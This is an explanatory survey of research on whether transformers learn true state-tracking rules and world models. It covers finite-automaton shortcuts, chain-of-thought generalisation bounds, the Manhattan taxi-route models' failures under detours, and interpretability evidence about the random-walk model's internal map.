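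Suppose *C* is 10, the alphabet has two letters, and each letter moves the automaton on with probability one half. A random string of 10 letters takes the automaton all the way through once in 1,024 tries, while a string of 20 letters does so 59% of the time. Doubling the length cuts the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of about 600. The bound gives no guarantee for strings shorter than 10 letters, however many the training set has. Experiments on three families of small tasks showed the same pattern, but the constants in the bound are too large for Henry and colleagues to predict actual training lengths.

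Ordinary training can fall well short of these guarantees. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), transformers without positional encodings (signals that mark each token's position) got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length, even on the benchmark's simplest class of automata, which never return to a state they have left. Transformers with rotary encodings, a common type, held up until inputs were roughly ten times the training length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) may explain such failures. It presents evidence that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length, whereas recurrent networks share one across lengths.

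### Shortcuts past the individual steps

A transformer can be almost perfect at its training length without having learned a rule that works at every length. Liu and colleagues explain how this happens for finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and a fixed rule for how each token changes the state. Following an automaton one token at a time takes one step per token, and a transformer has far fewer layers than that. But each token also defines a function from states to states, and a network can combine these functions before it has computed the current state.

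On the five-position line with walls, "right" sends positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. Two rights in a row send them to 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. One layer can combine neighbouring pairs of moves, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on, so about seven layers are enough for 100 moves because 2⁷ is 128. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input, and they prove that every finite automaton has one. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. The line with walls needs two, using a construction that finds the walker's latest contact with a wall. But part of that network must widen as the walks get longer, so one built for 100 moves may not work for 200.

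Ordinary training also finds shortcuts. On each of 19 automata, the best of 20 transformers got over 99% of states right on new sequences of 100 tokens. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain their accuracy. For the walker on a line with walls, some attention heads detected when it was at a wall, as in the two-layer construction.

Each of these shortcuts, when complete, gives the right state for every input of its length, so it is not a superficial correlation. The shortcuts fail because the network computes an intermediate quantity other than the state, such as the total in the parity task, and training covers only some of that quantity's values. An LSTM, which updates its state token by token, remained perfectly accurate on the altered parity inputs. A transformer did too, after it learned to write out each state and attend mostly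 to recent tokens.

### Chaining familiar steps

Writing out intermediate steps before the answer is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can reuse a single-step rule as often as it needs. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved a bound for tasks where the training data contain every kind of step but no complete chain:

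$$R_{\text{final}}\;\le\;\frac{B\,k}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

The chain has *T* steps of *k* tokens each. *B* is a cap on the loss for one token, and *R*ᵢ is the average loss at step *i* when all earlier steps are correct. *R*_final is the loss on the answer when the model continues from its own steps.

The proof uses the fact that, until its first mistake, the model has written exactly the correct chain, so its input is one that *R*ᵢ already covers. If the most likely token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least one bit. A wrong step of *k* tokens therefore has an average loss of at least 1/*k* bits per token, so mistakes are rare when step losses are small. After a mistake, the proof assumes the largest possible loss. With ten steps of one token each, an average loss of 0.001 bits at each step and probabilities clipped at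 1% (which makes *B* about 6.6 bits), the final loss is at most 0.066 bits.

The bound relies crucially on each step being in distribution, meaning that the model trained on the kinds of inputs that the correct chain produces at that step. Only the combination of steps may be new. If the training inputs for a step differ from these, the bound gains a term for the largest change in loss that the difference could cause for any function the model could have learned. Like Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, this term can be large enough to make the bound useless.

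The theorem also gives no separate guarantee for the model's own rollout, the chain it writes. After a mistake, the next input may be unlike anything in training, and the theorem does not guarantee that the model will recover or limit the damage. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake carries through to the answer, so the loss does grow in proportion to the sum. The bound also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token and that the text still in its context contains everything required for the next step.

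They tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to apply up to nine operations to a string of symbols, such as reversing or rotating it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training chains | Writes steps? | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
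| 3 operations | no | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps helps a lot. But the model trained on single operations scored 91.8% on three operations and only 22.3% on nine, where a constant error rate per operation would have given about 77%. The steps were probably not fully in distribution. In this format, each step lists the operations still to come, so a nine-operation problem begins with a much longer list than any in the single-operation training data.

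In another test, one of the five operations appeared in training only by itself. Accuracy on nine-operation chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation it was. When the model no longer restated the remaining operations and the current string at each step, average accuracy on seven-operation chains fell from 85% to 68%.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar context

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, got much worse results from small models they trained from scratch. Their tasks apply two operations to a short string of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. If the model is given APPL and must apply F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer.

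The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations they had seen in training. After training on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, they got it right 0.01% of the time when they had to apply F1 twice. The intermediate step was always right, but the final answer was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models following F1–F2, the most similar combination from training.

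The training data allow that mistake because F2 came second whenever F1 came first. A model could therefore learn "after F1, always apply F2" without reading the second instruction. For a double F1, that rule gives CCYN, but the right answer is APPL. Both this rule and the rule of reading each instruction fit the training data perfectly, so this is another case of non-identifiability.

This result is compatible with the bound for chain-of-thought reasoning. Training on F2–F1 included applying F1 as the second step. But a transformer's input also includes the original instructions, and "F1, then F1" never occurred in training, so the second step was out of distribution given the full input. A model can also reach the right answer after a wrong intermediate step. Models trained only on F1–F2 always got the intermediate step of F2–F1 wrong because they applied F1 first, but their answers were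 always correct because the order doesn't affect the result.

Changes of length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that counting did not generalise when all the training examples had the same length, so it is weak evidence about models trained on varied lengths. Models trained on a single number of operations also failed on other numbers. Changes of format, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the prompt, lowered accuracy too. Insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters or the operations lowered accuracy more than changes elsewhere.

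Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data. Their experiments support this for models that learned from a handful of combinations. They saw similar trends after fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data, so pretraining alone does not seem to remove the problem. The models of Liang and colleagues, which coped much better with new combinations, had trained on five operations in many different chains. That variety may explain much of the difference, though neither study varied it on its own. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models quickly learned a missing combination when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed it.

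## How taxi-route models cope with detours

In a larger test of varied training, Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers, each on a different kind of route through Manhattan. All three models chose legal turns almost every time. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn, two of the models failed on more than 90% of trips, while the one with the most varied training still completed every trip. The usual tests had barely shown this difference, and much of the paper explains why.

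### Legal moves without a map

Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a finite automaton. A model recovers this automaton if, after any legal history, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal one. They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, where the model gives a positive probability to every legal next token and zero to every illegal one.

A continuation is legal if each of its tokens is legal where it appears, and the model can generate it if each token has a positive probability there. A model that gets every next token right therefore gets every continuation right. Conversely, a single token is also a continuation, so a model that gets every continuation right gets every next token right.

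Almost exact prediction guarantees much less than exact prediction does. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid and keep playing until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

A program that ignores the history and gives each column a probability of one seventh can make an illegal move only when some column is full. In a grid 1,000 rows high, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with room in every column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The program's accuracy is therefore above 99%, even though it stores nothing about the board.

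### Compression and distinction

A better test can be based on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Myhill and Nerode showed that a finite automaton can describe a language if and only if its histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

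For any two different states of this smallest automaton, some continuation is therefore legal from one and illegal from the other, but it may be very long. For example, on a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, the shortest continuation that separates an empty board from one with a single disc in column 1 is 1,000 discs dropped into column 1, which fit only on the empty board. A test limited to 900 moves would find no difference.

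Vafa and colleagues call the set of such separating continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. The boundary between states *q*₁ and *q*₂ contains every continuation that is legal from *q*₁ but becomes illegal from *q*₂ only at its last token. Similarly, a model's boundary between histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ contains every continuation that the model accepts after *s*₁ but rejects after *s*₂ only at the last token. A trained network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01.

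Two scores compare the boundaries. Write *B* for the true boundary and *B̂* for the model's. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\{x\in B:\ \text{the model separates } s_1 \text{ from } s_2 \text{ by } x\}|}{|B|}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\{x\in \hat B:\ x \text{ really separates } q_1 \text{ from } q_2\}|}{|\hat B|}$$

The distinction test measures precision and recall on histories that lead to different states. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so their true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

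For example, suppose that the walker on the five-position line may now make any legal move, and that a faulty model counts the rights but ignores the lefts. The histories "right, left" and "stay, stay" both lead to position 1, but the model places the walker at 2 after "right, left" and at 1 after "stay, stay". It therefore accepts four rights in a row after "stay, stay" but rejects them after "right, left", so its compression score for this pair is 0.

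One example of the distinction test compares the sequences "right, left" and "right", which lead to positions 1 and 2. Four rights in a row are legal only from position 1. The model places the walker at position 2 after both sequences and treats them alike, so its recall is 0.

The model does better on "right" and "right, right", which lead to positions 2 and 3. Among continuations of up to four tokens, the true boundary has four members: three rights in a row, and the three ways of inserting one "stay" before the last "right". The model's boundary includes all four, so its recall is 1. But it also includes the three continuations that have "left" in place of "stay", which are legal from both positions, so its precision is 4/7, or 0.57.

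Both tests are needed. The Connect-4 guesser treats all histories alike, so it scores perfectly on compression, but its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of boards.

### Three ways to cross Manhattan

The routes come from records of New York taxi rides in early 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched pickups and dropoffs to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, which they call streets. Each link has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns and an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states.

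They built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths.** Each ride follows the shortest route by distance. The set has 2.9 million sequences and 120 million tokens.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** The researchers lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, and recomputed the shortest routes under 50 such changes. This gave 31 million sequences and 1.7 billion tokens.
- **Random walks.** Each route starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns, and its endpoint becomes the destination. The set has 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens.

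For each set they trained two transformers, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept the one that did better on held-out data. This was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

On new pairs of origins and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, even though it was trained only to predict the next turn. The table compares the usual measures with the new ones. "Legal turn" is the share of cases in which the most likely next token is legal, and "probe" is the accuracy of a linear probe trained to read the current intersection from the last layer.

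| Training routes | Legal turn | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for legal turns are due to rounding, since every model made some mistakes. They still mean more here than they would in Connect-4, because an intersection has about two exits on average, so a direction chosen at random from the eight would be legal only about a quarter of the time.

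The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but half the time it fails the compression test, which checks whether it treats two routes to the same state alike. This test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked the probability the model gave each of their tokens after the other route. A single token below the threshold meant failure. If the continuations average 50 tokens, that makes 1,500 checks, and a model with an independent 0.1% chance of failing each check would pass the test only 22% of the time. When the researchers compared only single next tokens, the random-walk model scored 100%.

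### Detours

For the detour test, the model generated a route from an origin to a destination, always taking its most likely turn. At each step, the researchers had a fixed chance of replacing that turn with a detour. A random detour was any legal turn, and an adversarial detour was the model's least likely legal turn. Every detour left a way to reach the destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the percentage of valid trips, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

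| Detours | Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

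In MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the drop as what happens when 1% of the streets close. The published test kept every street open and introduced detours at a rate of 1% per turn. Because the map didn't change, the test belongs with the mildest kind of alteration, in which the inputs are legal but were rare or absent in training. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so about 32% of trips would meet at least one detour.

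That 68% is very close to the shortest-path model's completion rates of 69% and 66%. The noisy routes average about 52 turns, which leaves 59% of trips without a detour. The noisy-route model completed 52% and 64% of its trips. These rough calculations suggest that the two models hardly ever recovered from even one wrong turn.

The training data may explain why. Vafa and colleagues point out that their data contain only one shortest path between any two points, and that this could limit what a model learns. With only one path, the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far determine the current intersection. A model could therefore predict every turn correctly without using the earlier turns to work out the current position, much as the run rule predicts the habitual walker. After a detour, the model needs those turns to work out the position.

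On a random walk, by contrast, the position depends on every turn, and there are far too many possible routes to memorise. MIT's article similarly suggests that random data works better because it shows the model a wider variety of possible next steps.

Model size and the amount of training are less likely explanations. The noisy-path model did no better than the small shortest-path model, although it had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and trained on more tokens (about 8.4 billion over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion in one). But the random-walk set contained three times as many different routes, so the number of routes, their kind, or both could explain the random-walk model's advantage. Vafa and colleagues saw the same advantage for random data in models of the board game Othello.

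The random-walk model was trained on routes made of random legal turns, so a few random detours are nothing new to it. The same turns take the shortest-path models well outside their training distribution, so it would still be too generous to say that the random-walk model generalises better to detours. The last two columns are harder for it because the replaced turns can keep it from reaching the destination for a long time.

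Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later tested the random-walk model on 10,000 trips, more than in the original test, with adversarial detours at the 75% rate. The model reached the destination and stopped there on 64% of trips, compared with 51% in the original test. It made an illegal turn on 26% and stopped in the wrong place on 11%, so not every failure at this rate involves a street that does not exist.

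### Drawing the model's map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, let the model generate a route for each, and traced the routes on a map that at first had intersections but no streets. For each legal turn, their algorithm added the real street. For each illegal turn, it added a false street in that direction, leading to whichever intersection within half a mile allowed the route to continue longest. An intersection could have at most four exits, with no two in the same direction. Under these limits, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the routes onto the map.

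The resulting map has many streets that could not exist. Some are labelled "northwest" but run east, and others would have to pass over the streets between their ends. Other settings of the algorithm, and routes from the other two models, also gave incoherent maps.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model with a perfect map would produce a similarly tangled map if it made occasional mistakes. They took valid routes and changed the direction of a random turn in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's own routes that were invalid. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one. If anything, this control included too many wrong turns. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test, only 8.5% of the model's trips included an illegal turn, although 19% did not reach the destination.

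So the model's errors are not isolated slips like those in the control, but this does not show that its map is wrong. A control route with one changed direction otherwise follows real streets, so the algorithm can often repair it with a short false street to the correct next corner. The control does not include the errors of a driver who has a perfect map but is mistaken about which corner they are at. That driver's turns fit another part of the city, so the algorithm has to add false streets to accommodate them.

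The map test also used origins and destinations that were unusually far apart. Beckmann and colleagues calculate a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. Distance cannot fully explain the incoherent maps, because Vafa and colleagues also got them from 50,000 routes between typical pairs, and more than 95% of those routes were valid. With so many routes, though, even a small error rate puts many false streets on the map.

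### How far the scores can be trusted

The compression and distinction scores depend heavily on the threshold for accepting a token. Vafa and colleagues tried several values, and the table gives their results for the random-walk model. Compression at 0.01 is 0.46 here, compared with 0.50 in the main test, because the samples were smaller.

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
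|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a high threshold, small differences in probability count as failures. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the model fails the compression test at 0.01, even though it has made no error about the streets. With a very low threshold, the model accepts nearly everything and can no longer tell states apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold, and no row is perfect. But the scores at 0.0001 are fairly good, and on their own would hardly suggest that the model is very far from the true map. The ranking of the models is more secure, because the random-walk model also came out ahead overall when the researchers accepted tokens by rank or cumulative probability.

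Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the "ad hoc" threshold and propose a test without one. They look for a legal sequence after which the model's most likely next move is illegal. One such sequence proves that the model is not sound, meaning it does not always continue legally. Their test also works for worlds that no finite automaton can describe, whereas Vafa and colleagues' metrics require a known automaton. But their test does not show whether the model can produce every legal sequence.

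They also note that adversarial detours push a model towards unlikely sequences but are not chosen to cause errors directly. On chess models trained on random games, an opponent that chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply caused more failures than one that played the least likely legal move. A model that passes the detour test may therefore still fail against a stronger adversary.

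They also point out that next-token training on expert chess games does not separate illegal moves from legal but bad ones, because neither occurs in the data. The same applies to taxi routes, which affects how to interpret the shortest-path models' low scores. A legal turn away from the destination almost never appears in a shortest path, so a model that fits the data well should give it a probability near zero. The distinction test then counts that turn as rejected. A model with a perfect map could therefore have low recall if it had also learned to produce efficient routes. The detour test is fairer in this respect, because it never requires the model to give a wasteful turn a high probability. The shortest-path models failed that test as well, so the evidence against them does not depend on the threshold.

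The scores also depend on which trips are tested. Teoh and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction to train a network with as many layers as the original random-walk model, but much narrower ones. They used the same random walks, with six passes instead of one. Their network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of trips with random detours at the 75% rate, compared with 0.50 and 74% in the original study. But they tested only start and end points up to 50 moves apart, so that failures of long-range planning would not look like errors in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on both networks, compression was almost the same, at 0.523 for the new network and 0.524 for the old one, while success with adversarial detours was 78% and 63%. The gain on detours seems to be real, but the higher compression score probably came from the easier trips. Such differences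 in test trips can mislead researchers who use the scores to compare training methods, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) do with the same taxi data in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*.

A model that navigates poorly can also get a good compression score. Beckmann and colleagues found a score of 0.40 for a network early in training, when only 1.8% of its trips stayed on real streets. A model can continue two routes to the same place in the same wrong way, and the test counts that as agreement.

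The hardest limitation to overcome is that a model's outputs do not reveal why it failed. An illegal turn could come from a wrong map, from losing track of the current position on a correct map, or from a poor choice of turn when both are right. Similarly, a low *compression* score does not establish that the model failed to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and read the current intersection from the random-walk model's internal activations at the end of each route. The reading was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test.

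In another test, pairs of 12-move routes stayed fixed and only the destination changed. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away, but 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away, and illegal turns were about 150 times as frequent at the longer distance. Both routes still gave the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases, so most of these failures must have arisen during the long continuations rather than where the two routes met.

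## What the taxi model represents and why detours break it

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the cause of the illegal turns in the internal activations of the random-walk model, the best of the three taxi models. They concluded that it has a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, and that it usually makes mistakes because it loses track of its position on that map. This contradicts what Vafa and colleagues concluded from the same model's routes.

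### Reading and moving the taxi's position

The random-walk model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors from moments in the training rides when the taxi was there. Subtracting the overall average left a direction that represents that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current vector. At layer 18, this gave the right intersection for 99.7% of about 200,000 positions, and for 99.6% of intersections the reading was right at least 90% of the time.

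The directions also encode where the intersections are. A linear function fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the other 20% almost exactly (R² = 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network). The study did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

To test whether the model uses the position they could read from it, Beckmann and colleagues edited that position, an intervention they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. From the intersection one block west of the destination, the right move is east. At layer 11, the researchers subtracted the direction representing the first intersection and added the one representing the second. If the model uses this code to choose its turns, its top choice should change from north to east.

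The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test this way. On a set of 200 scenes, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. They also used these 200 scenes to choose the edit's strength, so 93% may be slightly high, but it is still far above both controls.

### Streets

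A map also needs connections between its intersections. Beckmann and colleagues first checked which exits the model associates with each intersection. They passed each intersection's average vector through the model's output step and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. Knowing the legal moves isn't enough to know where each street leads, so they tested that in two ways.

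The steering test starts from a short artificial prompt whose internal vectors are averages over many rides, so it contains no particular route. The researchers added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The probing test uses ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass directions, a linear probe reads the model's current vector and predicts the vector direction that represents the next intersection. Beckmann and colleagues left a quarter of the intersections out of the probes' training and tested on those, so the probes could not rely on memorising each street. The probes chose the correct next intersection out of 4,516 for 89.2% of legal moves, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled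 answers.

The probes show that the information is available, while steering gives some evidence that the network itself moves from one intersection to the next. But steering is the less dependable measure. While a smaller model was training, the top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% even as the probe score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt suits some stages of training better than others, and they treat a high steering score as evidence that the model represents streets without treating a low score as evidence against it. Even on the better measure, about one answer in ten is wrong, despite the description "highly faithful".

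### Keeping track and heading for the goal

The random-walk model mostly tracks the taxi by updating recently stored positions, much as the walker's counter updates its total, rather than by rereading all the turns at each step, as a transformer could. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information stored at earlier tokens, accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Keeping the last six stored positions brought it back to 91.7%. Accuracy stayed at 99.0% when they instead removed the directions for the earlier moves.

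The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They sorted positions into 16 groups by this bearing, averaged the model's vectors in each group, and found a plane in which the angle of the model's vector gives the bearing. On new rides the median error was 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1°.

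Removing the compass reduced the share of trips that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had no effect on either.

### How the model loses its place

The model stores thousands of intersections in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. About 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is 48.1° from its nearest neighbour's, whereas completely separate features would be 90° apart.

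Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength 500, in arbitrary units. If the nearest neighbour's direction is 48.1° away, the cosine between them is 0.67, so the neighbour gets a reading of about 335 even without noise. Noise has to add another 165 before the neighbour overtakes the true intersection. If the signal drops to 200, the neighbour's reading drops to 134, and noise of 66 is enough. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60, the neighbour would overtake about 0.3% of the time at a signal of 500 and 14% of the time at 200. At a signal of 200, noise alone would also push about two in 4,500 unrelated intersections above the true one.

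The strength of the signal for the current intersection depends on the trip. Beckmann and colleagues took 800 unfinished rides and changed only the destination, from one close to the taxi to one far away. The signal weakened in 87% of the rides. It is also weaker on unusual routes and at intersections whose directions overlap with many others, and noise grows with the number of moves taken.

The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Training almost never covers such positions, because a random walk tends to stay near where it has been and its destination is wherever it stops. Only 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides are this late and this far from the goal. The share is 5.4% on trips between the distant pairs used for the map test, and those positions produce 57% of the illegal turns.

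Adversarial detours at the 75% rate lead to the same situation, because the forced turns almost always point away from the destination. By move 60, the taxi is typically about 30 moves from its goal. Beckmann and colleagues found no distinct drop in the signal after a single forced turn. The harm builds up as the detours take the taxi along an improbable route and keep it far from its goal. The shortest-path models, by contrast, hardly ever recovered from even one wrong turn.

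Once the signal is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active one, and the model then favours the moves that are legal there. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by what was active just before them. The table gives percentages for each test. (About 6% of the illegal turns in the map test were unlucky draws of moves to which the model gave almost no probability.)

| Just before the illegal turn | Map test | Adversarial detours |
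|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 25 | 33 |
| A wrong intersection with an unrelated direction is strongest | 29 | 49 |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others add illegal moves | 24 | 9 |
| A signal for stopping is active, with high noise | 16 | 9 |

They also caused illegal turns deliberately, by weakening the signal and adding noise on rides where the model had the right position. In another experiment, on 400 positions late in successful rides, they added the direction for a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the model's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. Random directions of the same size caused illegal moves in up to 12% of cases.

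There is therefore good evidence that a weak signal and noise cause the failures. The role of overlap is less clear. In the largest group of failures, the competing intersection has almost no overlap with the true one (a median cosine of 0.08 in the map test), and Beckmann and colleagues place these cases outside the range where superposition explains the error. The two smaller random-walk models that Teoh and colleagues trained are also evidence against a simple link between overlap and failure. Their nearest intersections are slightly closer together than the large model's, at 47.1° and 42.2°, yet on the distant pairs a wrong intersection was strongest on only 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large model. The smaller models were trained for longer, which may have given them a stronger or cleaner signal.

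### Affordance packing

Many of these slips do no harm, because the model gives similar directions to intersections that have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a place allows. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Intersections near each other in the city also have somewhat similar directions, but this effect is weaker.

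Suppose the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and the model places it at another corner with the same two exits. Any move that is legal at the second corner is also legal at the first. In the harmless slips, the wrong intersection typically had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to the true one and shared all its legal moves. In the slips that led to illegal turns, the typical similarity was 0.38, and the two intersections shared only a third of their legal moves. The packing also gives the model time to recover. Its stored earlier positions are still mostly right, and the large model corrected about two thirds of its slips within five moves.

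The groups are the next-token partition, a division of states by their legal next tokens, which next-token training rewards most directly. Checkpoints of a smaller random-walk model show that the groups form first. After 1% of training, Beckmann and colleagues could read the complete set of legal moves from the model's vectors for 98% of intersections, but they could reliably identify only 22% of the individual intersections. By the end of training they could identify 99.6%, and the grouping had loosened a little. The packing may therefore be mostly a leftover from early training. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it also helps to preserve itself by protecting against slips, but nobody has compared the model with one that lacks the packing.

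### Strengthening the correct position

If the model fails because it loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should reduce the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Unedited | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between distant pairs with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
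| Adversarial detour trips that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

All three results improved, which supports the researchers' explanation. The edit removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test, about a third in compression and only a quarter on detours, where more than one trip in four still failed. The edit may understate how much a clean position signal would help, because it does not remove the noise and because some detour trips fail when the model stops in the wrong place without making an illegal turn. It helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical fix, since the researchers had to supply the true position from outside the model.

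The unedited score of 63.1% is higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same model and the same rate of adversarial detours. Their standard error of five percentage points implies a sample of about 100 trips. Beckmann and colleagues got the newer, more precise figure by running the original test code on 1,000 trips, and a separate run of 10,000 gave a similar 63.6%. The small original sample is the most likely explanation for the gap, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so a difference in the choice of trips may also have contributed.

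### The models trained on shortest paths

The other two taxi models look very different internally. The table gives the share of intersections or moves that pass each test. For the compass, it gives the typical error after steering.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
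| Probe finds the next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal moves recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Compass error | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both shortest-path models can use the direction to the goal, but they show little sign of having a usable street map. This fits their training, in which the taxi always headed efficiently for its goal.

The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% seem to conflict with the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose linear probes identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time in both models. Part of the difference comes from the method used to read the position. In a separate test of the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a trained probe and 53.9% with their averages, so the model holds more information about position than the table suggests. But edits along the probe's directions changed the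 next move as intended only 20.5% of the time. On intersections left out of their training, probes scored 50.3% and 33.2% for the two shortest-path models, compared with more than 99% for the random-walk models. A probe for the walker's run rule would be misleading in the same way.

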